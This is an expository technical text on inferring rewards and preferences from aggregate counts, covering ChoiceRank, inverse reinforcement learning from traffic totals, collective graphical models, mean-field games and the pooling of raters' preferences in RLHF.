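Daily traffic counts, such as 700 cars on the motorway and 300 on the coast road, don't show who was driving. Losing this information has no effect on inferring the reward in some models but makes it impossible in others, even when everyone in the population shares the same reward.

### Arrivals and departures

The most favourable case comes from Maystre and Grossglauser (2017), in *ChoiceRank*. People move around a network of places, such as the pages of a website, and each place j has a single attractiveness score λ_j. From place i they choose among the places they can reach, N(i), in proportion to the scores:

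$$p_{ij} = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \lambda_k}.$$

This is Luce's rule, after the psychologist Duncan Luce. A place has the same score wherever people come from. If c_ij is the number of moves from i to j, the log-likelihood of all the moves is

$$\ell(\lambda) = \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\Big[\log\lambda_j - \log\sum_{k\in N(i)}\lambda_k\Big] = \sum_j c^{\text{in}}_j \log\lambda_j \;-\; \sum_i c^{\text{out}}_i \log\sum_{k\in N(i)}\lambda_k,$$

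where $c^{\text{in}}_j$ counts arrivals at j and $c^{\text{out}}_i$ counts departures from i. The first term depends only on where moves end and the second only on where they start. Arrivals and departures are therefore a sufficient statistic for the scores, and tracking individuals would add nothing. Maystre and Grossglauser also prove that no smaller summary is sufficient.

Suppose 100 guests leave each of two hotels, and every guest chooses between walking to a museum and walking to a park. The museum gets 120 visitors and the park 80, so the museum's score is 1.5 times the park's. A full log might show that 60 guests from each hotel went to the museum, or 90 from one and 30 from the other. Both logs give the same scores, but the second would be strong evidence that the two hotels' guests choose differently, which we can't learn from the totals.

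A destination's score is not the same as its popularity. Suppose instead that a small hotel's 100 guests can reach only the museum or the park, while a large hotel's 300 guests can reach only the museum or the beach. The museum gets 200 visitors, the park 50 and the beach 150. All 50 park visitors must have come from the small hotel, so half of its guests chose the museum. Estimating that share from the visitor totals for the museum and park would give 80% (200 out of 250).

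The ChoiceRank algorithm corrects for this by repeatedly dividing each place's arrivals by its exposure:

$$\lambda_j \;\leftarrow\; \frac{c^{\text{in}}_j}{\sum_{i\,:\,j\in N(i)} \big(c^{\text{out}}_i \big/ \sum_{k\in N(i)}\lambda_k\big)}.$$

With all scores at 1, the small hotel contributes 100/2 = 50 to the exposure of each place its guests can reach, and the large hotel contributes 150. The museum's exposure is 200, the park's 50 and the beach's 150. Each place's exposure equals its arrivals, so all three are equally attractive.

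The scores aren't always unique. If visitors to a gallery choose one of two painting rooms and then one of two sculpture rooms, nobody ever chooses between a painting room and a sculpture room. Doubling both sculpture scores changes no prediction, so even a complete log couldn't determine how the two kinds of room compare. Maystre and Grossglauser add a prior that guarantees a single best estimate on any network, but in the gallery the prior alone determines this comparison. The estimate may therefore predict choices poorly if the gallery opens a door that offers both kinds of room.

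They tested the method on three data sets for which they had the true number of moves along each link. They hid these numbers from the algorithm and used them only to check its estimates. The last column compares its error with that of an observer who goes by popularity, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true choice probabilities:

| Data | Places | Links | Moves | Error compared with popularity |
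|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia, March 2016 | 2.3 million | 13.2 million | 1.2 billion | about a third |
| Hungarian news site | 41,001 | 974,560 | 7.0 million | about half |
| New York shared bicycles, 2015 | 497 | 5,209 | 3.4 million | somewhat lower |

The Wikipedia result depends on records of the page each visitor came from, which a plain page counter lacks. The researchers used these records to keep only the 18% of traffic that came from other Wikipedia pages.

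The weaker result for bicycles probably reflects distance, because a station can be attractive to riders nearby and useless to those across the city. Maystre and Grossglauser show that arrivals and departures remain sufficient if each link has a known weight that accounts for factors such as distance. If the observer knows the distances but not how much riders mind them, and the log of each weight is proportional to distance, the observer also needs the total distance ridden.

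### From scores to rewards

ChoiceRank doesn't mention rewards, but the Boltzmann-rational model leads to the same rule in some environments. Suppose moves always succeed and the reward depends only on the current place. The Q-value of moving from i to j is then R(i) + γV\*(j). R(i) is the same for every option, so it cancels, and the choice probabilities follow Luce's rule with

$$\lambda_j = \exp\big(\beta\gamma V^*(j)\big).$$

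The score therefore measures a place's value, which includes everything it leads to. A dull index page can have a high score because it links to good articles. An observer who knows β and γ can recover a place's own reward by computing R(j) = V\*(j) − γ max V\*(k), where k ranges over the places reachable from j. If the scores are unique up to scale, the reward is determined up to a constant.

The derivation requires V\* to be the same for everyone, which fails when commuters have different destinations. Two drivers may dislike traffic equally but value the same turn differently because it leads only one of them home.

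### Road counts and trip endpoints

Maximum-entropy IRL can handle different destinations because it compares whole paths between the same endpoints. The observer can treat visits to each road as a separate feature, so that every road r has its own reward R(r). If n_r is the number of cars counted on road r and N_od is the number of trips from origin o to destination d, the log-likelihood is

$$\sum_r n_r R(r) \;-\; \sum_{o,d} N_{od}\,\log Z_{od}(R),$$

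where Z_od adds up exp(total reward) over all paths from o to d. The paths enter only through the road counts. As long as everyone shares R, the observer doesn't need to know which cars on a road were going where. But, as with one driver's monthly totals, the observer still needs the number of trips for each origin and destination.

The same counts, 700 cars on the motorway and 300 on the coast road, can support opposite conclusions about which road has the higher reward, depending on which roads were open to each driver. If all 1,000 drivers had a choice, the motorway's total reward is higher by ln(700/300), or 0.85. If 500 of them started in a suburb that only the motorway serves, 200 of the other 500 chose the motorway and 300 chose the coast road, so the coast road's total reward is higher by 0.41. If instead 300 started in a village that only the coast road serves, every driver with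 a choice took the motorway, and no finite reward difference fits.

Transport researchers use a closely related model called recursive logit. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, show that under certain assumptions it uses the same soft Bellman recursion as maximum-entropy IRL, and that researchers have to solve the recursion separately for each destination. They also describe a newer model that works with flows directly. For each origin and destination, it finds the road flows x that maximise u·x − Ω(x), where u lists the roads' utilities and Ω is a penalty that keeps the traffic from all taking one route. As many cars must leave each junction as enter it, apart from trips that start or end there.

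Tran and colleagues warn that matching observed routes is not enough to predict the effect of a toll. Drivers who leave the motorway slow the coast road for everyone else, so the observer also needs a model of congestion.

### Staying put or swapping places

Road counters record people moving, but many other totals record only how many people are in each place. Suppose a firm employs 100 guards like Dan, and every ten minutes a camera counts 50 in the lobby and 50 in the car park. Nobody may be moving, or all 100 may be swapping places between photographs. The counts are the same in both cases, even though the guards strongly prefer staying in the first and moving in the second.

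If guards move from the lobby to the car park with probability a and back with probability b, the average share in the lobby is b/(a + b). An even split shows only that a equals b. It fits a = b = 0.1 and a = b = 0.9 equally well, although these imply opposite preferences, as they did for Dan.

Under Luce's rule, if each place has one score and guards in either place can choose to stay or move, an even split means equal scores, so the guards move half the time. This answer comes from the rule, since the average shares fit it perfectly whatever the guards are doing. A counter on the connecting door would distinguish the two cases, because it would record no crossings in the first and 100 every ten minutes in the second.

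Exact counts at every step can also help show how often the guards move. If the guards decide independently and sometimes move, the number in the lobby varies, typically by about 5 either way. When both leaving rates are a, successive counts have a correlation of 1 − 2a, which is 0.8 for guards who move a tenth of the time and −0.8 for those who move nine tenths of the time. But this variation is easy to miss in large populations. With a million people, it is typically 500, or 0.1% of the number in each place, and a 1% counting error would hide it.

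A population that starts out of balance is much more informative. If all 100 guards begin in the lobby, about 90 will still be there after one step at the lower rate, compared with about 10 at the higher rate.

### Places that nobody counts

The difficulty grows when some places have no counter. Gao, Zahran and colleagues (2020), in *Infinity Learning*, give an example with four states in a row. In each of two Markov chains, the rows show where people go next from each state:

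| From state | First chain: to states 1, 2, 3, 4 | Second chain: to states 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.9 |
| Long-run shares | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 |

An observer who counts only states 1 and 2 gets 40% and 30% from both chains, however long the record, even though the second chain spends twice as much time in state 4 as the first. Neither chain follows Luce's rule, because the ratio between the probabilities of going to states 1 and 2 depends on the starting state. Assuming the rule would exclude both chains, but the two known shares would still not be enough to determine the three unknown score ratios.

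Totals can determine behaviour only if the model has few enough unknowns. On a map of 36 places with every move possible, an unrestricted policy has 36 × 35 = 1,260 independent probabilities, but the long-run shares supply only 35 independent numbers. Luce's rule reduces the unknowns to 35 ratios, which the shares determine in this case. An observer who counted the moves between every pair of places could estimate all 1,260 probabilities without Luce's rule. If everyone in the population follows the same memoryless policy, these counts are as useful for estimating it as full trajectories.

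The restriction also has to be roughly true. Gao and colleagues wanted to predict how often an overloaded server drops requests, using counts from quiet periods when the queue was nearly empty. In simulations that matched a standard queueing model whose only unknown was the speed of service, they estimated speeds of 25.00 and 25.08 when the true speed was 25. On a real test system for voice calls, the same model's predictions of the share of dropped calls were off by 449% on average. A model with more than 200 unknowns, which assumed little more than that only a new call can lengthen the queue, still had an error of 80–100%.

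### Inferring movement from noisy counts

Collective graphical models can be used to infer how a population moved between successive counts. Daniel Sheldon and Thomas Dietterich introduced them in 2011 for problems such as bird migration, where volunteers can count the birds in an area but can't follow each one.

The model assumes that all individuals move independently with the same transition probabilities p_ij. If n_i of them are in place i, the probability of a particular set of movement counts n_ij is

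$$\prod_i \frac{n_i!}{\prod_j n_{ij}!}\prod_j p_{ij}^{\,n_{ij}}.$$

The factorials count the ways of choosing which individuals make each move. The movement counts must also match the totals before and after the moves.

Suppose 60 guards are in the lobby and 40 in the car park, and ten minutes later the numbers are 54 and 46. Six guards may have moved from the lobby to the car park and none the other way, or seven and one, and so on up to 46 and 40. If each guard moves with probability 0.1, the most likely explanation is that eight left the lobby and two entered it, with a probability of 28%. The expected number who left the lobby is 8.6.

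Real counts contain errors, so the full model adds the probability of each recorded count given the true one. If the transition probabilities are unknown too, the observer can use EM with the movement counts as the hidden data, as with misread states. For IRL, each round of EM would refit a reward that generates the probabilities, instead of refitting the probabilities directly.

The calculation is easy for two places but quickly becomes impractical as the map and the flock grow. One bird on a map of 36 cells has 36 possible positions. A flock of 3,600 can be spread over those cells in about 10⁸⁴ ways, and the observer also has to consider the movements from each arrangement to the next.

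Large populations also make approximations more accurate, because individual randomness averages out. Liu, Sheldon and Dietterich (2014), in *Gaussian Approximation of Collective Graphical Models*, replace the exact distribution of the counts with a Gaussian that has the same means and correlations. They tested it on simulated birds that crossed a 6×6 grid in 20 steps, starting together in one corner. The birds' moves depended on distance, wind, the direction of their destination and a tendency to stay where they were. The observer knew the strength of these influences and received a noisy count for every cell at every step. This table shows the error in the inferred movement counts:

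| Number of birds | Gaussian approximation | Earlier approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 40.1% | 35.0% |
| 360 | 7.6% | 16.4% |
| 1,080 | 3.4% | 16.6% |
| 3,600 | 1.7% | 17.8% |

The errors measure how far the approximation is from the result of a very long random-sampling run, not from the birds' true movements. They show that the approximation reproduces the exact model's answer for large flocks, but not how much can be learned about the movements from the counts.

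In a separate test on a 4×4 grid, Liu and colleagues also learned the four weights that set the strength of the influences. This is closer to IRL, since the weights describe what the birds favour in a move. The task is feasible partly because these four weights determine every transition probability on the map. The Gaussian method did worse than the earlier one when there were 16 or 160 birds, and it sometimes overfitted the data.

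Singh, Haasler and colleagues (2020), in *Inference with Aggregate Data*, use a different approximation. They replace log a! with a log a − a, which is accurate for large a, and treat the counts as fractions of the population. The problem then becomes

$$\min_{N}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(N \,\Vert\, M)\quad\text{subject to the observed totals},$$

where M is the distribution over paths that the model predicts and N is the inferred one. In other words, the observer changes the predicted movement as little as possible to fit the counts. The size of this problem doesn't depend on the number of people.

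It is also a form of optimal transport, the problem of moving goods from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Here the cost of a path is the negative logarithm of its probability, and an entropy term spreads the movement over many paths.

The standard solution, Sinkhorn's algorithm, rescales the predicted movements until they match the totals. The model predicts that 54 of the 60 guards in the lobby stay and 6 leave, while 36 of the 40 in the car park stay and 4 leave. That puts 58 in the lobby, not 54. The algorithm multiplies each count of guards ending up in the lobby by 54/58 and each count ending up in the car park by 46/42. This makes the starting totals slightly wrong, so it rescales the counts to match those, and alternates between the two steps until both sets of totals match. It ends with 8.7 guards leaving the lobby and 2.7 coming back, close to the exact averages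 of 8.6 and 2.6.

For longer sequences, Singh and colleagues combine this with belief propagation, which passes information between neighbouring time steps so the observer doesn't have to list whole paths. They prove that the combined method converges when the links between the variables form no loops, as in a sequence of time steps. With 5,000 simulated birds, it was faster than the existing methods they tested. They also followed two simulated crowds across a 20×20 grid with only 16 sensors, each of which counted the people connected to it. The inferred positions looked similar to the true ones for both 100 and 10,000 people, but the observer knew the transition probabilities in advance.

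Repeating the whole calculation takes longer each time new counts arrive. In *Incremental inference of collective graphical models*, Singh, Haasler and colleagues (2020) therefore keep only the most recent counts and a summary of what they inferred from earlier ones.

### Commuters who learn from day to day

So far the population's transition probabilities have stayed fixed. Commuters may instead change their routes as they learn about the traffic, and this can make totals more informative. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics*, model this with two equations. If c_t(i) is the cost of route i on day t, such as its travel time, commuters update their perceived cost V_t(i) and choose a route as follows:

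$$V_{t+1}(i) = (1-\eta)V_t(i) + \eta\, c_t(i), \qquad P_t(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{e^{-\theta V_t(i)}}{\sum_m e^{-\theta V_t(m)}}.$$

The learning rate η is the weight given to the latest day, and ρ is the probability of not travelling. The number θ measures how strongly commuters avoid costs, so it combines β with the size of the reward for saving time.

If all commuters share these three numbers and the same initial perceptions, they all have the same choice probabilities on any given day, so it makes no difference which of them took which route. Wu and colleagues prove that the daily number of people on each route then gives the same posterior as a log of each commuter's daily route.

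The proof that the data determine the three numbers assumes that the observer knows the daily costs and what commuters expected at the start. It also requires at least three days of data. On at least one day before the last two, the difference in cost between two routes must differ from what commuters expected at the start. Otherwise commuters have nothing to learn, and the learning rate does not affect their choices.

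An example shows why the two later days matter. Suppose commuters start with no preference between two routes, and on the first day the coast road is 10 minutes slower. With θ = 0.2 and η = 0.5, 73% of those who travel take the motorway on the second day. With θ = 1 and η = 0.1, the figure is also 73%, because only the product of θ and η matters that day. If both routes take equally long on the second day, the motorway's share on the third day is 62% in the first case and 71% in the second, because commuters with a higher η learn faster and so also forget the first day's delay faster.

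When the initial expectations are unknown, the costs have to vary more. In particular, the cost differences must not grow or shrink by the same factor every day, since the observer could confuse that pattern with fading initial beliefs. For the estimates to converge to the truth, the costs must also keep changing in informative ways, because further days add little information once the costs settle down.

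These results apply to counts of people on whole routes. Road detectors count cars on single stretches, and many combinations of routes can give the same stretch counts. Wu and colleagues see this as a major obstacle to learning about commuters from detector data. However, stretch counts can be enough under stronger assumptions. If a route's perceived cost is the sum of its stretches' perceived costs, and the observer knows how many people travelled between each pair of places each day, the argument for maximum-entropy IRL also applies. Daily counts on each stretch are then sufficient for η and θ, even though the route counts remain unknown.

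Wu and colleagues applied the model to evening trips between three pairs of places in Ann Arbor, Michigan, over 66 days in spring 2022. Each pair had clearly different routes between them. For one pair, about three people a day chose between a highway, which took 11.0 minutes on average, and local roads, which took 11.9. The estimated learning rate was 0.024, so the weight of earlier beliefs would halve in about 28 days. The evidence for learning is moderate, with a posterior probability of about 83% that the rate was above 0.0105, the level the researchers had chosen as large enough to matter.

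They also estimated that commuters didn't travel on 61% of days. This figure depends on the number of potential commuters, which isn't in the data. The researchers assumed ten commuters for the pair with the highway, because they never saw more than that on one day.

A good fit to daily totals doesn't prove that people learn in the assumed way. Wu and colleagues tested their model on simulated travellers who followed a different rule, gradually switching from slower routes to faster ones. The model still predicted the share on each route reasonably well after enough days. But totals can sometimes show that a model is wrong. In a laboratory experiment, the model reproduced the daily counts when participants had to commit to a route at the start. When participants received news about a risky road partway through the trip and could change course, the model missed several features of the counts,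 especially on the route that included that road.

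## Data pooled from people with different goals

Counting cars can be as informative as following individual drivers when all commuters share one reward, but not when they want different things. Suppose half of a thousand commuters take the coast road on 90% of mornings and the other half on 10%. Together they take it half the time, so an observer who fits one Boltzmann-rational reward with β = 1 will infer that the two roads are equally good. In fact, the coast road's reward is higher by ln 9, or about 2.20, for the first half and lower by the same amount for the second.

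If the council closed the coast road, each commuter in the first half would lose 1.98 per morning on average (90% of 2.20), and each in the second half would gain 0.22 because they could no longer take the coast road by mistake. The pooled reward predicts no gains or losses.

Pooling also distorts the estimated strength of preferences. Suppose the coast road's reward is higher by 4 for half the commuters, while the other half don't care which road they take. The first half take the coast road on 98.2% of mornings and the second on 50%, which makes 74.1% overall. A single reward fits this with a gap of ln(74.1/25.9), or 1.05, although the average gap is 2. The estimate is too low because people who already take the coast road nearly every day can't take it much more often, however much they like it. Raising the first half's gap from 4 to 40 would raise the average to 20 but the pooled estimate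 only to 1.10.

### Why the pool doesn't behave like one person

Under the Boltzmann-rational model, the log-odds between two options equal β times the difference in their Q-values, so the log-odds of A over C must equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. Suppose half the commuters prefer the park route to the motorway by 4 in log-odds and the riverside route to the park route by another 4, while the rest have no preference. When people choose between two routes at a time, the pooled log-odds are 1.05 for park over motorway and 1.05 for riverside over park. The model then requires 2.10 for riverside over motorway, but the pooled figure is 1.10, so no single reward can fit all three comparisons, whatever the value of β.

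*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves, using three options, that a single reward usually can't reproduce the averaged preferences of people with different rewards. If everyone has the same reward, the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A have the same product as the three reverse probabilities. Averaging over people with different rewards usually breaks this equality.

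An observer can sometimes detect a mixed group this way. But if two halves of the group have exactly opposite tastes, the group splits evenly on every pair of options, and the data look the same as data from people who have no preference among the options.

### What individual records add

In the first example, two choices by the same commuter agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, but the pooled model predicts 50%. Over ten mornings, about 74% of the commuters would take the same road at least nine times, compared with 2% if they tossed a coin each morning.

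Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give a general formula for this. If one option is scored +1 and the other −1, and τ is the variance of people's average scores, then two different people disagree more often than one person disagrees with themselves, by exactly τ/2. The commuters' average scores are +0.8 and −0.8, so τ is 0.64. Different commuters disagree 50% of the time, and the same commuter disagrees with themselves 18% of the time, a gap of 0.32. The formula assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent, given their tastes.

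The average share on each road can't show any of this, though a series of daily totals could in principle. If the same thousand people drive every day and choose independently, the number on the coast road typically varies by about 9 in the mixed group and by about 16 in a group of coin-tossers. But a little rain would hide this difference if it affected everyone's choice.

Two choices per person show that tastes differ, but not how they differ. We would see the same figures if 39% of commuters always took the coast road and the other 61% took it on 18% of mornings. A model with two types of commuter has three unknowns (the proportion of one type and each type's rate of taking the coast road), but pairs of choices supply only two independent numbers. A third choice distinguishes the two explanations, because 36.5% of people in the original group would take the coast road all three times,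 compared with 39.4% in the alternative.

Consistent choices may also come from habit. Suppose all commuters have the same tastes but take the same road as the day before 82% of the time. Choices on consecutive days then match as often as in the mixed group, but choices ten days apart match only 51% of the time. With lasting differences in taste, they would still match 82% of the time. The distinction matters for policy because a week's closure could change habits for some time afterwards, but not tastes.

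### Fitting several rewards at once

Multiple-intention IRL is the problem of finding several rewards in one set of demonstrations. A common approach uses expectation-maximization (EM) and treats each person's type as hidden. The observer starts with a guess at each type's reward and share of the population, then uses each person's whole record to calculate the probability that they belong to each type. The observer then refits each reward to everyone's data, weighted by these probabilities, updates the shares and repeats.

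One trip along the coast makes it 90% likely that a commuter belongs to the coast-loving half, so the probability that the next trip also uses the coast road is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Fitting a separate reward to that one trip would instead imply an infinite preference for the coast. Hierarchical Bayesian IRL extends the two-group calculation to tastes that vary continuously. It treats each person's reward as a draw from a population distribution and estimates both together, so the estimates for people with short records also use everyone else's data.

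The observer may not know how many types there are. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) addresses a similar problem, in which one demonstrator pursues an unknown number of subgoals. It uses a prior called the Chinese restaurant process, in which each observation either joins an existing group, with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one. If the parameter that controls how readily new groups form is set to 1, the tenth observation starts a new group with probability 1/10. Each group's reward is a bonus for reaching one state. The observer can infer the number of types from the data by applying the same prior to whole people instead of single actions. This requires knowing which person took each action, because otherwise one person with two goals looks like two people with one goal each.

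Economists use panel data, which follow the same people or firms over time, to estimate models with several hidden types. In *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) studied household purchases of cola, allowing up to ten hidden types in each of three income groups. Treating all households in an income group as one type made demand look up to 85% less sensitive to price than it was. It also understated the money needed to compensate households for a tax on sugary drinks by up to 90%.

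The main difficulty is computation, because the observer has to solve a planning problem for every type in every round. Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu reduce the computation by stopping each solution after a few steps. They prove that stopping early doesn't change the final estimate when rewards are linear in the unknown parameters and values are computed in either of two common ways. Fitting ten types took 4.8 minutes on average.

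### Varied tastes from market shares alone

Economists can also estimate how much people's tastes vary without tracking individuals. Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes published the standard method in 1995, using US sales of car models from 1971 to 1990. It relies on people in different markets having different options.

Suppose commuters in one town choose between a motorway and a coast road, and half take each. A second town has the same mix of tastes but also has a cliff road, as scenic as the coast road. If everyone were indifferent, each of the three roads would get a third of the traffic. If half the commuters prefer scenic roads and half prefer the motorway, each by 2.20 in reward, the motorway keeps 44% and each scenic road gets 28%. The cliff road takes most of its traffic from the coast road, because the same people like both.

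A single Boltzmann-rational reward can't produce this pattern, because the ratio of motorway to coast traffic would have to stay the same whatever other roads exist. Here it rises from 1 to 1.54. A change in this ratio is therefore evidence about how much tastes vary.

The general model gives option j the share

$$s_j = \int \frac{\exp(\delta_j + \sigma\nu x_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\delta_k + \sigma\nu x_k)}\, f(\nu)\, d\nu.$$

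Here δ_j is the option's average appeal, x_j is a characteristic such as scenery, and ν is how far a person's taste for it differs from the average. The function f is the assumed distribution of ν, often a bell curve, and σ sets how widely tastes vary. For each trial value of σ, the researcher finds the values of δ that reproduce all the observed shares. Such values always exist, so the shares in one market can't determine σ.

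Comparing markets helps only with a further assumption. The coast road in the second town might have unrecorded potholes, which would also raise the ratio of motorway to coast traffic. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes split each δ into a part explained by recorded characteristics and a remainder for unrecorded quality, and chose the parameters so that the remainder was uncorrelated with the characteristics of competing products. In the road example, this means assuming that towns with cliff roads don't tend to have worse coast roads. Prices can't be used this way, because sellers charge more for products with high unrecorded quality.

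The method estimates a distribution of tastes without identifying any individual's tastes. It also requires that distribution to be the same in every market, or to vary in a known way, for example with income. If the markets are towns, adding more of them helps only if their roads differ.

### People who affect one another

People with identical reward functions can still have conflicting interests, as when one driver's choice slows another's journey. A mean-field game models such conflicts in a very large population. Each person's reward and transitions depend on their own state and action and on the distribution of everyone's states, called the mean field. No single person can change the mean field. In equilibrium, everyone's policy is a best response to the mean field, and following that policy produces the same mean field.

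Suppose the coast road always takes 20 minutes, while the time on the motorway is proportional to the share of drivers using it: 20 minutes if everyone does, 10 if half do. Drivers care only about time. In equilibrium they all take the motorway, because it is faster whenever anyone is on the coast road, and the average journey takes 20 minutes. If someone could assign half the drivers to each road, the average would be 15.

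An observer who assumes that the drivers act as a team has to explain why none of them take the coast road. A team would put everyone on the motorway only if each trip along the coast had some drawback as bad as at least 20 extra minutes of travel. The observer would therefore wrongly infer that the drivers strongly dislike the coast road.

In 2018 Yang and colleagues proposed treating the whole population as one decision-maker, whose state is the mean field and whose reward is the population's average reward. This turns the game into an MDP, so ordinary IRL applies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, show that this is valid only under full cooperation, when everyone pursues the average reward. They also claim that the two approaches agree whenever the equilibrium is unique, but the drivers are a counterexample, since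 they take 20 minutes in their only equilibrium and 15 under the best team policy.

Chen and colleagues' own method first estimates the mean field from the data and holds it fixed. Each person then faces an ordinary planning problem, and the method looks for a reward that makes the observed policy a best response. They compared the two methods in five simulated games with 100 agents each. After learning the rewards, they changed the transition probabilities and computed the best team policy under each learned reward. The table shows how far it diverged from the best team policy under the true reward, so lower is better:

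| Game | Agents' interests | Individual method | Population method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in product quality | Conflicting | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Spread of malware | Conflicting | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Conflicting | 7.09 | 7.55 |
| Virus infection | Shared | 1.54 | 1.89 |
| Left-right | Shared | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The individual method was much better in two of the three games with conflicting interests and only slightly better in rock-paper-scissors, but the differences in reward earned were small. In the investment game, for example, the two policies scored −35.5 and −35.9, and the best possible score was −35.1. In the two cooperative games, the population method earned slightly more.

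The individual method also needed fewer games to learn from, because each game supplied 100 individual trajectories but only one for the population. It was again more accurate in simulated battles between two teams of 64 when members of a team had partly conflicting interests. But it needs individual trajectories, so it cannot be used when only totals are available.

Newer work applies maximum causal entropy to these games. Anahtarci and colleagues published two versions in 2025, both using discounted rewards. One is for rewards that are weighted sums of features, and the other is for a much more flexible class. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* extends them to people who care about their long-run average reward. Its method requires the policy to match average features, as usual, and also to keep the mean field unchanged from one step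 to the next.

The usual proof that the soft Bellman equations have only one solution fails without discounting. The paper repairs the proof by removing a fixed part of the transition probabilities. In simulations of malware and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the true ones.

These methods assume that the mean field is known and never changes, which limits what they can reveal about how people respond to crowds. If the motorway is equally busy every day, an observer can't tell whether drivers avoid it because of the traffic or because of the road itself. Predicting the effect of a toll would require data from days with different amounts of traffic.

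### One reward for many raters

Companies that train language models often pool preferences in the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two replies to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a single reward to all the choices using the Boltzmann formula for two options, known in this field as the Bradley–Terry model. They then train the language model to produce replies with high rewards. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model, but as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, it has the same difficulty with raters who disagree.

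Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity and unrecorded facts that make one person look inconsistent. They imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the information is vital for a minority.

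Suppose 80% of users prefer other content by 1 and 20% prefer information about the grant by 10. On average, users prefer the grant information by 1.2. But they choose it in only 42% of comparisons, so the fitted reward is 0.34 higher for the other content. Training on that reward would make the chatbot mention the grant less.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the fitted reward ranks replies by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another reply chosen at random. Much as in feature matching in maximum-entropy IRL, the best fit makes each reply's predicted win rate equal its observed win rate. A higher reward means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards follow the same order as the observed win rates.

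This ranking matches the ranking by average reward if people's disagreements follow the same distribution for every reply and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Otherwise the two rankings can differ, even when the majority prefers the reply with the higher average reward in every pair. Voters can also gain under this rule by misreporting their preferences, so raters may have a reason to exaggerate.

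A reply's win rate depends on which other replies it is compared with. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, with two equally large groups and three replies, the second reply has the highest average reward. Doubling how often the third reply appears in the data, from 2% to 4%, moves the first reply ahead of the second, because the first beats the third more often than the second does. The raters' preferences haven't changed, and more data of the same kind would not correct the error. Similarly, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that near-copies of a reply should not affect the result, a condition that standard RLHF fails.

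Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner.

### Detecting disagreement among raters

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a distribution of rewards to each reply instead of a single number. They tested this on a public data set in which some raters had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful, combining the two sets without labeling which was which. Differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data, which indicated that the model was missing information.

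They also used the distributions to make the reward model more cautious. They collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model preferred the harmful reply to a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25% of the time. Scoring each reply by a value near the bottom of its estimated distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy on harmless questions fell from 68% to 66%. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since the same model preferred the harmful reply 32% of the time when it used average scores.

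A wide distribution doesn't show whether raters disagree or make mistakes. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no method can tell which if raters have to choose and nobody records who they are. An even split could then mean that everyone chooses at random, that two camps disagree permanently, or that nobody has a preference. Depending on the cause, the right response might be to average out the noise, personalise the replies or ask further questions. Repeated answers from the same raters reveal lasting disagreement, and a "no preference" button reveals indifference. In simulations built on the same assumptions, a rule that used only anonymous choices picked the right response little more often than chance, while adding both kinds of data made it reliable.

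Asking raters to choose among three replies instead of two can also help. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) consider raters with opposite tastes, who split evenly on every pair of replies. They show that one three-way choice from each rater is enough to determine the whole distribution of tastes, given unlimited raters, sufficiently varied replies and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. This works for the same reason as in the cliff road example, because a third reply takes more support from whichever of the other two appeals to the same people. They also use EM to sort raters into types and train a separate language model for each.

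### Estimating and combining raters' rewards

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't reliably identify the reply with the highest average reward. In the example with gaps of 4 and 0, a group in which everyone has a gap of 1.05 would make the same choices overall, even though its average gap is about half as large.

The developer can recover the average gap by asking one rater of each type about every pair. With gaps of 4 and 0, both raters choose A 49.1% of the time and both choose B 0.9% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these figures is 4, and dividing by the number of types, 2, gives the true average of 2. Shirali and colleagues tested this with the language model Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The learned reward agreed with the average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6%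 for standard training.

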